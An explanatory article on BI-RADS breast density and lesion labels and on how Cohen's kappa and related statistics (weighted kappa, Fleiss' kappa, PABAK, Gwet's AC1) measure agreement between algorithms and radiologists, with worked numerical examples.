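# Comparing algorithm–radiologist agreement with agreement among radiologists in breast imaging, using Cohen's kappa

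## What radiologists label on a breast image

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Radiologists, the physicians who specialise in reading medical images, use mammograms to look for breast cancer and record what they see with a fixed set of labels. Computer algorithms now assign many of the same labels. Researchers often judge an algorithm by how closely its labels agree with those of radiologists, and by whether they agree as closely as radiologists do with each other. They usually measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance. The meaning of a given kappa depends heavily on the label, because a laboratory can later check some labels but not others.

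Fat lets most X-rays through and looks dark on a mammogram. Fibroglandular tissue, the milk-producing glands and the fibres that support them, stops more X-rays and looks white. Radiologists call a breast with a lot of this tissue dense. A routine examination includes two images, or views, of each breast: the craniocaudal view from above and the mediolateral oblique view from the side. Many clinics now use digital breast tomosynthesis, in which the machine takes several images along an arc and software reconstructs thin slices. The software can also compute a flat "synthetic" mammogram from the same data. Synthetic images look somewhat different from ordinary digital ones, and Anant, Hernández López and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning*, cite earlier work in which the format changed the density that radiologists reported.

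In agreement studies, a reader is the radiologist or other physician who labels the images, either for a study or in routine practice. US federal rules, listed in eCFR's *Quality standards*, set minimum requirements for routine practice. A physician needs a licence, either specialty certification or three months of formal training, 60 hours of education in mammography, and 240 examinations read under supervision in the six months before starting. After that, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months, an average of 40 a month. Many breast specialists read far more, so two qualified readers can differ considerably in experience.

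Radiologists take their labels from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). The ACR published the first edition in 1993 and the fifth in 2013. It released the current edition, BI-RADS v2025, on December 1, 2025, according to Radiology Business' *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines*. Agreement studies use three kinds of BI-RADS label: density categories, lesion descriptors and final assessments.

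### The three kinds of label

A density category describes the breast tissue as a whole. The four categories are A, almost entirely fatty; B, mostly fat with some scattered dense patches; C, "heterogeneously dense", with enough dense tissue to hide a small mass; and D, "extremely dense", where mammograms miss more cancers. Researchers often group A and B as "non-dense" and C and D as "dense". Radiologists choose the category by eye. The fourth edition of BI-RADS, from 2003, tied each category to a quarter of the scale from 0% to 100% dense tissue. The ACR dropped the percentages in the fifth edition and put more weight on whether the tissue could hide a cancer.

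Lesion descriptors apply to a particular spot on the image. For a mass, the reader names a shape (such as oval or irregular) and a margin, which may be circumscribed (sharply outlined), obscured by other tissue, indistinct, or spiculated (with lines radiating from it). For calcifications (specks of calcium), the reader names a form and a distribution. Coarse and round forms are typically benign, while amorphous, coarse heterogeneous, fine pleomorphic (small and varied in shape), and fine linear or branching forms are suspicious. The distribution ranges from diffuse, across the whole breast, to a tight group or a line. An asymmetry is an area of extra tissue that lacks the outline of a mass. Architectural distortion means the normal tissue pattern looks pulled or puckered, with no definite mass visible.

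The final assessment sums up the examination and points to what should happen next.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete: the reader needs more images or earlier mammograms |
| 1 | Negative |
| 2 | Benign finding |
| 3 | Probably benign: at most a 2% chance of cancer |
| 4 | Suspicious: a chance above 2% and below 95%, often split into 4A, 4B and 4C |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy: 95% or more |
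| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proved |

Density categories run in order from A to D, so readers who choose B and C disagree less than readers who choose B and D. Some forms of kappa give partial credit for these smaller disagreements. Final assessments are also ordered, but only from 1 to 5, and the steps are uneven. Categories 1 and 2 are both normal results, while the step from 3 to 4 usually separates a follow-up scan from a biopsy. Category 0 falls outside the order because the assessment is incomplete, and category 6 does because the diagnosis was made before the image. Descriptors are mostly just names. In v2025 the ACR lists them from least to most suspicious where practical, which gives a rough ranking but no set distance between, for example, "obscured" and "indistinct".

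The labels also differ in how fully later outcomes can confirm them. A pathologist can examine tissue from a category 4 or 5 finding, and follow-up usually shows whether a category 1 or 2 was right. US facilities must audit their readers against such outcomes every year. Descriptors can be only partly checked this way. A biopsy shows whether a cluster of calcifications was cancer, and biopsies from many patients show which forms carry the most risk, but they can't show whether "amorphous" was the right word for a particular cluster.

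No biopsy can confirm a radiologist's label for breast density. Software can estimate the volume of dense tissue, but that estimate is another measurement that needs justification, and researchers long lacked a consensus on which method came closest to the true density.

When there is no outside check on a label, researchers look at whether readers agree. Inter-reader agreement is agreement between different readers on the same images, and intra-reader agreement is one reader's agreement with their own earlier labels of the same images. According to *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density*, both are imperfect for density, and readers disagree most often between neighbouring categories such as B and C.

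The reference standard is the label against which researchers score an algorithm, whether or not that label is correct. One study can use reference standards of quite different quality. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026), three radiologists read every image without seeing the reference diagnoses, one another's readings or the outputs of the AI models under test. The researchers scored judgments of malignancy against whether the lesion was malignant or benign. They scored density against a reference density category, so "sensitivity" for density meant the share of examinations with a reference label of C or D that the reader or model also called dense, rather than the share of disease cases detected.

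### Why a density category matters to a woman

Dense tissue hides cancers because small tumours and the tissue around them both look white on a mammogram, according to the University of Cambridge's account of a British screening trial. The effect shows up in interval cancers, which are found between a normal screening and the next one. The cohort study *Volumetric breast density and risk of advanced cancers*, which measured density with software, found interval cancers after a negative screen in 7.0 of every 1,000 women with extremely dense breasts and 1.4 of every 1,000 other women.

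Women with denser breasts also have a higher risk of developing breast cancer. Bodewes, van Asselt and colleagues (2022), in *Mammographic breast density and the risk of breast cancer*, pooled studies that used digital images and the fifth-edition categories. The odds of cancer for women in category D were 2.11 times those for women in B (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.42) and 3.89 times those for women in A. For C against B the ratio was only 1.28, before adjustment for other risk factors. The ratio for D against B was higher in the two studies where radiologists graded density by eye (2.32) than in the three that used software (1.81). With so few studies the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that visual grading predicts risk less well than software does. Risk figures like these are the nearest thing to an outside check on density labels, but they apply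 only to groups and can't show whether a particular woman belonged in B or C.

On September 10, 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates mammography in the United States, began enforcing a rule that every report must give one of the four density categories and every patient must get a plain-language summary, according to the FDA's *Important Information* page on the rule. A woman in category A or B reads that her breast tissue is not dense. A woman in C or D reads that it is dense, and that other imaging tests may help find cancers in some people like her. The wording therefore changes between B and C, where readers tend to disagree. About half of American women over 40 have dense breasts, according to Applied Radiology's *US FDA Updates Mammography Regulations With Breast Density Notification Requirement*. Japan's health ministry said in June 2026 that doctors would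 have to tell women about dense tissue as part of screening, according to The Japan Times' *Japan’s breast cancer screening rules take a big, belated step forward* (2026).

The line between C and D matters more for extra scans. Since 2022 the European Society of Breast Imaging has recommended that clinics offer an MRI scan every two to four years to women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts (category D). *HHS breast cancer screening plan* (Gounder, 2026) summarises the large Dutch trial of this approach, which followed 40,373 women with extremely dense breasts and normal mammograms. There were 2.5 interval cancers per 1,000 screenings in the group invited to have an MRI and 5.0 in the group with mammograms alone. MRI also produced about 80 false alarms per 1,000 screenings, and the trial did not track deaths.

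*Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (Gilbert, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in women with dense breasts and a negative mammogram. A shortened MRI found 17.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, contrast-enhanced mammography 19.2 and automated ultrasound 4.2. The trial did not estimate overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on screening, found too little evidence in 2024 to say whether extra ultrasound or MRI does more good than harm for women with dense breasts. A woman's access to these scans can depend on which of two adjacent density categories one radiologist chooses.

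### How an algorithm learns to give the labels

Most density algorithms learn from past reports. In a typical experiment, Anant and colleagues took 10,000 screening examinations in each of two formats, digital and synthetic, from one health system in St. Louis, and paired each with the density category recorded in the clinic's reporting software. They started with neural networks already trained to classify everyday photographs. During training, the network predicts a category for an image, and the training program compares the prediction with the category in the report and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. The team used 80% of the examinations for training, 10% to choose settings and 10% for testing. They kept all of a patient's images in the same portion so that the network was not tested on patients it had been trained on.

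On digital images, one of their networks matched the report on 72.7% of test images with four categories, and on 91.5% with two, dense and non-dense. Most errors were between neighbouring categories. The report is the only standard, so the network learned to predict what a radiologist at that clinic would probably have written, including any habits those radiologists share. A smaller mismatch is that the radiologist graded the whole examination, while the network graded each view separately. The team also chose equal numbers of digital examinations from each category, although B is the most common in ordinary screening. The mix of categories affects kappa, sometimes strongly.

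Other groups have used the same method on a larger scale. The review *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk* describes a network that Lehman and colleagues developed with images from 39,272 women. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* describes a newer approach that relies on written instructions. The researchers gave radiologists and multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, the same short BI-RADS reference document and asked both for answers in the same format.

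### What BI-RADS v2025 did to the labels

An agreement figure is specific to the set of labels the readers chose from, and v2025 changed that set. ACR (2025) lists the revisions alongside the 2013 edition. The table shows the revisions that affect mammography labels. Its last column gives a judgement on whether researchers can carry old labels over to v2025 without reviewing the images again.

| 2013 label | v2025 label | Can old labels carry over? |
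|---|---|---|
| Mass margin "microlobulated" | "Indistinct" | Yes |
| No "lobulated" mass shape | "Lobulated" restored | No, a reader must look again |
| Calcifications "coarse or popcorn-like" and "dystrophic" | "Coarse" | Yes |
| Calcifications "round", with "punctate" as a subset | "Round" | Yes |
| Calcifications "milk of calcium" | "Layering" | Yes |
| "Developing asymmetry" | No such descriptor | Mostly, as a focal asymmetry |
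| Category 0, one wording | Category 0, two wordings | Only if the report gives the reason |
| "Breast composition" | "Breast density" | Yes, the four categories remain |

Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) note in *BI-RADS v2025* that "microlobulated" is still used to describe margins in ultrasound but no longer in mammography, so a study that mixes the two needs two lists of margins. They also report that a finding seen on one tomosynthesis projection can now be enough to count as a mass, whereas the 2013 edition required it to be seen on two views.

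Merging two labels can raise the raw share of cases on which readers agree but cannot lower it. If one reader wrote "dystrophic" and another "coarse", they disagreed in 2024 but would agree today, even with no change in how either reads the image. Kappa may not rise, because having fewer labels also makes chance agreement more likely. Restoring "lobulated" gives readers one more way to disagree. If an algorithm has a higher kappa on the v2025 descriptors than radiologists had on the 2013 ones, the change in vocabulary may therefore explain some of the difference.

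Density is almost unchanged in v2025. Dana Smetherman, the ACR's chief executive, told Radiology Business that the new name was meant to match the wording of the federal rules. The important change for density came in 2013, when the fifth edition dropped the percentages. Labels from before that change are still in use. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses a public collection of digitised film mammograms whose density grades predate the fifth edition, and sorts 1,345 views of cancers into 713 non-dense and 632 dense on that older scale.

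The FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard #26* (2025) now allows American reports to describe density in the singular ("The breast is extremely dense") or in a short form that begins "Breast Density:". Extracting density labels by searching only for the older plural sentences will miss examinations reported in these forms.

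## Computing kappa from a table of labels

Suppose an algorithm and one radiologist each assign a density category to the same 200 mammograms. The counts below are invented, but as in real results, B and C are the most common categories and the disagreements are between neighbouring categories.

| Algorithm's category | Radiologist: A | Radiologist: B | Radiologist: C | Radiologist: D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
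| A | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 66 | 12 | 0 | 84 |
| C | 0 | 14 | 58 | 6 | 78 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 86 | 76 | 18 | 200 |

The 12 in row B, for example, are mammograms that the algorithm called B and the radiologist called C. The matches lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. They add up to 14 + 66 + 58 + 12 = 150, so the observed agreement is 150/200, or 0.75.

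### Why the share of matches is not enough

An algorithm that ignored the images and labelled every mammogram B would match this radiologist on 86 of the 200, or 43%. If the only labels were dense and not dense, the same algorithm would match on 106, or 53%. Some agreement is therefore possible without using the images, and the amount depends on how many categories there are and how often each rater uses them.

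Course notes from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* use invented data on 100 subjects to show how percentage agreement can mislead. Observer A says "yes" to 20 subjects and "no" to 80. Observer B also says "yes" to 20 and "no" to 80, and agrees with A on 80 subjects. Observer C says "no" to everyone and also agrees with A on 80. Observer D says "yes" as often as A does, but D's answers are unrelated to A's, yet the two agree on 68. B and C therefore have the same percentage agreement with A, and D's is only somewhat lower, although only B's answers are related to A's.

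In a published review of caesarean sections, also described in the notes, pairs of doctors agreed on whether the operation had been appropriate in 60% to 82.5% of cases. Doctors answering at random would have agreed on 50% of cases if they each called half the operations appropriate, and on 68% if they each called 80% appropriate. The review did not report how often the doctors chose each answer, so readers cannot tell how much of the agreement was beyond chance.

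### Cohen's formula

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa for this purpose in 1960, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, recount. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement, the share of cases the two raters would label alike if each kept their own label frequencies but labelled independently.

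To find p_e, multiply the two raters' frequencies for each category and add the results. Both raters put 10% of the mammograms in A, so they would both choose A by chance on 10% × 10%, or 1%, of cases. The algorithm uses B for 42% and the radiologist for 43%, which gives 18.06%. For C the figures are 39% and 38%, giving 14.82%, and for D they are 9% and 9%, giving 0.81%. The total is 34.69%, so p_e is 0.347, and

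κ = (0.75 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347) = 0.62.

The same calculation can be done with counts of mammograms. The algorithm and the radiologist agreed on 150 of 200 mammograms, and chance alone would produce about 69 agreements. They therefore agreed on about 81 more mammograms than expected by chance, out of a possible 131 more. Kappa is 81 divided by 131, or about 0.62.

A kappa of 1 means the raters agreed on every case, 0 means they agreed as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less often than that. With the label frequencies in this table, kappa could not fall below −p_e/(1 − p_e) = −0.53. This is one reason not to read kappa like a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

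The kappa of 0.62 measures agreement beyond chance. The table doesn't show which rater was right, so it can't give the percentage of correct labels. The chance term is a baseline that assumes a kind of random labelling no trained reader does, so it doesn't mean that the radiologist guessed on 69 mammograms. This baseline depends on how often each label is used, so kappa also changes with the mix of cases. Verbal grades for a range of kappas, such as "substantial", therefore need caution. A sample of 200 also leaves some uncertainty around the 0.62, which a bootstrap interval can show.

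### Giving partial credit for near misses

Cohen's original formula counts a B against a C as heavily as an A against a D. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, restrict it to cases where all disagreements are equally serious. When they aren't, researchers can use the weighted version from Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*. Each kind of disagreement gets a penalty, and

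κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement).

The observed weighted disagreement is the sum, over all cells in the table, of each cell's share of the cases times its penalty. The expected weighted disagreement is the same sum, calculated with the shares that chance would produce. If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, weighted kappa equals unweighted kappa.

The two common schemes base the penalty on the distance between categories. With linear weights, the penalty is 1 for neighbouring categories, 2 for categories two steps apart and 3 for A against D. Quadratic weights square these penalties, giving 1, 4 and 9.

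| Distance between the two labels | Mammograms observed | Mammograms expected by chance | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | 150 | 69.4 | 0 | 0 |
| One step | 50 | 96.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps | 0 | 30.7 | 2 | 4 |
| Three steps | 0 | 3.6 | 3 | 9 |

With linear weights, the observed penalty is 50 and the expected penalty is 96.3 + 2 × 30.7 + 3 × 3.6 = 168.5, so kappa is 1 − 50/168.5 = 0.70. With quadratic weights, the expected penalty rises to 251.5 and kappa to 0.80. The unweighted calculation, 1 − 50/130.6, gives 0.62 as before.

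The numerator is 50 in all three versions of kappa because every disagreement is one step, which always carries a penalty of 1. Only the expected penalty changes. Random labelling would produce disagreements of two or three steps on about 34 mammograms, while the algorithm produced none. Heavier weights increase the expected penalty for those larger disagreements, which raises kappa. *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) proves that quadratic weights give the higher value for any table in which raters never differ by more than one step. Most density errors are between neighbouring categories, so switching from linear to quadratic weights can be expected to raise kappa even if the algorithm is no better.

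Weighting does add information when some disagreements are between distant categories. Suppose a second algorithm also matches the radiologist on 150 mammograms and uses each category exactly as often, but 10 of its 50 disagreements are between A and C. Its unweighted kappa is still 0.62, but its linear kappa is 0.64 instead of 0.70, and its quadratic kappa is 0.68 instead of 0.80. Most clinicians would prefer the first algorithm because it never confuses fatty breasts with dense ones.

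The choice of weights matters just as much on real data. In an example from the University of York notes, a health visitor and a general practitioner rated the physical health of 366 patients from "poor" to "excellent". Unweighted kappa was 0.13, linear kappa 0.23 and quadratic kappa 0.35. The notes recommend setting the weights before seeing the data, because a researcher could otherwise pick whichever kappa looked best. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to choose the weights, but according to the notes, most people probably accept their software's default.

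Software can also express the weights as credit for agreement instead of penalties for disagreement, which gives the same kappa. With four categories, linear credit runs 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and quadratic credit runs 1, 0.89, 0.56 and 0. Under the quadratic scheme, a disagreement between B and C gets 89% of the credit for a match, which is generous if the B/C distinction is the one that matters.

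Weights don't have to depend on the distance between categories. In a made-up example with three diagnoses, Fleiss and colleagues gave no credit when raters split between categories 1 and 2, and two-thirds credit when they split between 2 and 3. This raised kappa from 0.43 unweighted to 0.51. A density researcher could assign a penalty of 2 for crossing the boundary between B and C and 1 for crossing either of the other boundaries, which gives a kappa of 0.72 on the 200 mammograms. Such a scheme makes it clear which errors matter, but the resulting kappa is hard to compare with other studies because few will have used the same weights.

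### Dense or not dense

Merging A with B (non-dense) and C with D (dense) leaves a table with two categories. Both raters say "non-dense" on 92 mammograms and "dense" on 82. The algorithm says "non-dense" and the radiologist "dense" on 12, and the reverse happens on 14.

Observed agreement rises to 174/200, or 0.87, and chance agreement rises to 0.50. Kappa is (0.87 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.74. It was 0.62 before, and it rose because merging A with B and C with D removed 24 of the 50 disagreements, leaving the 26 between B and C.

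In an example from the University of York notes, the possible answers to a question about coughing were "yes", "no" and "don't know". Merging "no" and "don't know" raised raw agreement from 0.73 to 0.78 but lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39. According to the notes, kappa tends to rise when researchers merge neighbouring categories on an ordered scale, because errors cluster between neighbours. It tends to fall after merging when errors are equally likely to land in any category. Density categories behave like the ordered case, while merging lesion descriptors could raise or lower kappa.

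There are three places to cut the density scale in two, and each cut has its own kappa.

| Cut | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, C and D | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| A and B against C and D | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| A, B and C against D | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Linear kappa is a weighted average of the kappas at every cut, here these three, with each weighted in proportion to its own 1 − p_e. Warrens (2011) showed this in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, building on a proof by Vanbelle and Albert. In this table, the B/C cut has 59% of the total weight and the other two have about 20% each, and the average is the 0.70 found earlier.

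A linear kappa is an average over the cuts between grades, so it can hide poor agreement at one of them. Warrens works through an older study in which two pathologists graded 118 slides of the cervix on a five-step scale from negative to invasive cancer. Their linear kappa was 0.65. They agreed well on which slides were negative, with a kappa of 0.78. But kappa was only 0.46 at the cut that would matter most to a doctor deciding on treatment, between cancer that had not yet spread into nearby tissue and cancer that had begun to.

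### Which version fits the question

A study of an algorithm that will help write the density notices American women receive should report the dense/non-dense kappa, here 0.74. A clinic that offers MRI only to women in category D needs the kappa for the cut between C and D. There the algorithm agrees with the radiologist on 94% of the mammograms, but kappa is 0.63. The algorithm put 12 of the radiologist's 18 category D women in D, along with 6 women the radiologist had put in C. If the clinic relied on the algorithm, a third of the women the radiologist would have sent for MRI would not be offered it, which the linear kappa of 0.70 does not show.

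A weighted kappa makes sense if the algorithm's category is used in something that needs all four categories, such as a cancer risk calculation. Linear weights are easier to defend because of their connection with the three cuts. The case for quadratic weights is that they make kappa work as an intraclass correlation, as Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973. This is roughly the share of the variation in the labels that comes from differences between the mammograms. Critics reply that quadratic kappa behaves more like a measure of association than of agreement. It is also the version most likely to make an algorithm look better than it is when all its errors are one step, so a study that reports it alone should give the unweighted figure as well.

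Unweighted kappa suits labels with no order, such as the shape of a mass. BI-RADS final assessments are harder to weight because the steps between categories are uneven, and linear weights would penalize a disagreement between categories 1 and 2 as much as one between 3 and 4. Comparing categories 1 to 3 with categories 4 and 5 is usually more useful clinically. Researchers also have to decide how to treat category 0, since distance-based weights can't be applied to it.

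### More than two readers

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, so a study with three radiologists has three pairs to compare, and one with five has ten. The simplest approach, which R. J. Light proposed in 1971, is to compute kappa for every pair and average the results. The chance term for each pair uses the two radiologists' own label frequencies, and the method works with any of the weights above.

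Researchers should report the separate kappas beside the average. If kappa is 0.75 for radiologists A and B, 0.55 for A and C, and 0.50 for B and C, the average is 0.60. The average alone doesn't show that C agrees less with A and B than they do with each other.

Fleiss' kappa, which J. L. Fleiss proposed in the same year, starts with the share of reader pairs that agree on each case. With three readers, that share is 1 if all three agree, one-third if only two do, and 0 if all three differ. Suppose three radiologists all agree on 130 of the 200 mammograms, only two agree on 66, and all differ on 4. The observed agreement is the average share, (130 + 66/3)/200, or 0.76.

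Fleiss calculates chance agreement by pooling all the readers' labels into one set of frequencies and summing the squares of those frequencies. If the pooled frequencies are 10%, 43%, 38% and 9%, chance agreement is 0.347 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.63. The original version has no weights, though statisticians have since added them.

With two readers, Fleiss' kappa becomes Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi is an older statistic that also pools the readers' label frequencies. Many authors nevertheless describe Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Cohen's, including James (2026) in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide for people who label text. Fleiss' kappa is still closely related to Light's average, and Conger (1980), in *Integration and generalization of kappas for multiple raters*, rewrote both in terms of agreement between pairs of readers.

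The two methods give different values when the readers use the categories at different rates. Suppose one radiologist calls 40% of mammograms dense, another calls 60% dense, and they agree on 80%. Under Cohen's method, chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and kappa is 0.62. Pooling the readers' rates gives 50%, so chance agreement rises to 0.50 and kappa falls to 0.60. With two readers, pooling can lower kappa but never raise it. In the 200-mammogram table, the algorithm and the radiologist have nearly identical frequencies, so the two methods give the same kappa to three decimal places.

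The study design usually determines whether to average pairwise Cohen's kappas or use Fleiss' kappa. If the same few radiologists label every mammogram, averaging over pairs takes into account which radiologist gave each label. If each mammogram goes to whichever three radiologists are on duty, there are no fixed pairs to average, and Fleiss' kappa, which treats readers as interchangeable, is the natural choice. A study should not compare Fleiss' kappa among its radiologists with Cohen's kappa between the algorithm and each radiologist, because any difference could reflect the change in chance correction as well as the change of rater. When all the readers labelled all the cases, it is safer to average pairwise Cohen's kappas for both.

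Some researchers count agreement only when every reader chose the same label. In the example of three radiologists, that would lower the observed agreement from 0.76 to 0.65, and kappa, calculated with the pooled frequencies, from 0.63 to 0.59. Without further detail, "kappa among three readers" could refer to any of these calculations.

### What a report must state

A study should print the full table of counts, with the algorithm's labels on one side and the reader's on the other. Readers can compute the unweighted, linear, quadratic and two-category kappas from the four-by-four table, but they can't recover the table from kappa, because many different tables could give a kappa of 0.62. The table also shows the direction of the errors, which kappa does not. Here the algorithm called 14 mammograms dense that the radiologist called non-dense, and did the reverse 12 times, so its errors are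 nearly balanced. An algorithm that erred 26 times in the same direction would have almost the same kappa, but it would send the wrong notice to a whole group of women. With several readers, the study needs a table for each pair.

Researchers who report weighted kappa should state which weights they used and why, and whether they chose them before seeing the results. On these 200 mammograms, weighted kappa could be 0.70 or 0.80, depending on the weights.

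The report also needs to state how many categories there were, which edition of BI-RADS they come from, and whether the researchers merged any, and if so, whether before or after the readers labelled the images. The timing matters because a radiologist choosing only between "dense" and "non-dense" may not draw the line between B and C. The report also needs to include mammograms without a usable label, such as those the algorithm could not process, because leaving out hard cases can raise kappa.

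James also asks for a confidence interval and a description of the raters, and warns that scores from different agreement statistics are not always comparable. A breast density study can report most of this information in one phrase, such as "unweighted Cohen's kappa, four density categories, BI-RADS fifth edition, averaged over three pairs of radiologists who each read all 200 mammograms".

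## Why equal agreement can give unequal kappas

Two radiologists who agree on 85% of mammograms can have a kappa of 0.70 or 0.32, depending on how often they use each label. Suppose that both decide, for each of 100 women, whether to recall her for more images. The counts below come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), which doesn't name its two categories. The radiologists recall about half the women in the balanced set and few in the skewed set.

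| Decisions on 100 mammograms | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Neither radiologist recalls | 40 | 80 |
| Only radiologist 2 recalls | 9 | 10 |
| Only radiologist 1 recalls | 6 | 5 |
| Both recall | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

In the skewed set, radiologist 1 clears 90 women and radiologist 2 clears 85. By chance they would both clear 76.5 and both recall 1.5, which makes 78 agreements. They agreed on 85, which is 7 more than chance out of a possible 22. In the balanced set, chance gives about 50 agreements, and they agreed on 35 more out of a possible 50.

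The skewed set also limits how much the radiologists can disagree. One recalled 10 women and the other 15, so even if they never recalled the same woman, they would disagree on only 25 and agree on 75%. In the balanced set, agreement could have been as low as 5%.

A. R. Feinstein and D. V. Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990. When most cases get the same label, the chance correction can turn high agreement into a low kappa, which is now usually called the prevalence effect. In a companion paper they suggested reporting agreement separately for each label. For recall, this is twice the number of women both radiologists recalled, divided by the total number of recalls the two made. In the skewed set, where the radiologists agree mostly on women neither of them recalled, that is 10/25, or 40%, while the matching figure for "no recall" is 91%. In the balanced set the two figures are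 86% and 84%.

The effect can be large in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because they both passed 52 and both failed one. When the researchers changed the agreements to 27 passes and 26 fails and kept the seven disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

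A single case can also change kappa a lot when one label is rare. If the examiners had agreed to fail one more of the dogs they disagreed on, kappa would have risen from 0.18 to 0.35. The same change in the balanced version would have raised it only from 0.77 to 0.80. A skewed set can still produce a high kappa if the raters rarely disagree. On the right eyes, where passes were almost as common, the examiners disagreed on 1 dog in 58 and kappa was 0.91.

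### When raters use a label at different rates

Kappa also depends on whether the two raters use each label equally often. Statisticians call a difference in these rates bias, though the term doesn't imply that either rater is wrong. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, compares two tables in which raters A and B agree on 60 of 100 cases. In the first, A calls 60 cases positive and B calls 70 positive, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, A calls 60 positive and B calls 30 positive, and kappa is 0.26. Kappa is higher for the raters whose rates differ more, which is the other paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described. This happens because chance agreement is 0.54 in the first table, where both raters call most cases positive, and 0.46 in the second, where only A does, so the same 60% agreement is further above chance in the second.

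Kappa's maximum is also lower when two readers call different proportions of cases positive. If A calls 60 of 100 cases positive and B calls 30 positive, they can agree on at most 70, and kappa can't exceed 0.44. One of the veterinary examiners failed 2 left eyes and the other failed 7, so their kappa couldn't exceed 0.41. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting this maximum next to kappa.

With two labels, one formula covers both effects. It uses two indices that Byrt, Bishop and Carlin recommended reporting in 1993. The prevalence index, PI, is the number of cases both raters put in one category minus the number both put in the other, divided by the total. The bias index, BI, is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, also divided by the total. Chance agreement is then (1 + PI² − BI²)/2, and

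κ = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

In the skewed set, the prevalence index (PI) is 0.75 and the bias index (BI) is 0.05, so PI² is 0.5625 and BI² is only 0.0025. Nearly all of the drop in kappa from 0.70 to 0.32 therefore comes from prevalence.

The bias index can't be larger than the share of cases on which raters disagree, so bias has little effect on kappa when they agree on most cases. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate the bias paradox with two tables that both have 90% agreement. Kappa is 0.44 when the ten disagreements split evenly and 0.74 when they all go the same way. But the label mix also differs, with the raters agreeing on 85 cases of one label and 5 of the other in the first table, and on 70 and 20 in the second. Making all ten disagreements in the first table one-sided without changing its mix raises kappa only from 0.44 to 0.46, while the bias index rises from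 0 to 0.10.

### Adjusted kappa and AC1

Byrt and colleagues also proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. It sets both indices to zero, which leaves

PABAK = 2p_o − 1.

PABAK is 0.70 for both the balanced and the skewed set because it depends only on the observed agreement, which is 85% in each. The older S coefficient of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein equals PABAK for two labels and also works for more. It assumes that raters choosing at random would use every label equally often, so chance agreement for four density categories is 25%. For the 200 mammograms used earlier to calculate kappa, S is 0.67 and Cohen's kappa is 0.62.

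Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some cases and in effect flip a coin on others. When at least one rater flips a coin, they agree half the time. No one can observe how many cases are coin flips, so Gwet estimated the share from how evenly the raters use the two labels, as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases the raters put in one of the categories. This is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when almost every case gets the same label. Chance agreement is half of it, so

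AC1 = (p_o − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π)).

In the skewed set, the radiologists mark 90% and 85% of women "no recall", so π, the average of the two rates, is 0.875. The estimated share of coin flips is 0.44, chance agreement is 0.22, and AC1 is 0.81. In the balanced set, AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa.

Gwet's main argument for AC1 uses two raters who each label 90% of the truly positive cases and 90% of the truly negative cases correctly. They agree on 82% of cases however common positive cases are.

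| Share of cases truly positive | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, but kappa falls almost to zero. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* similarly criticizes kappa for being unable to account for the possibility that raters put most cases in one category because most cases belong there.

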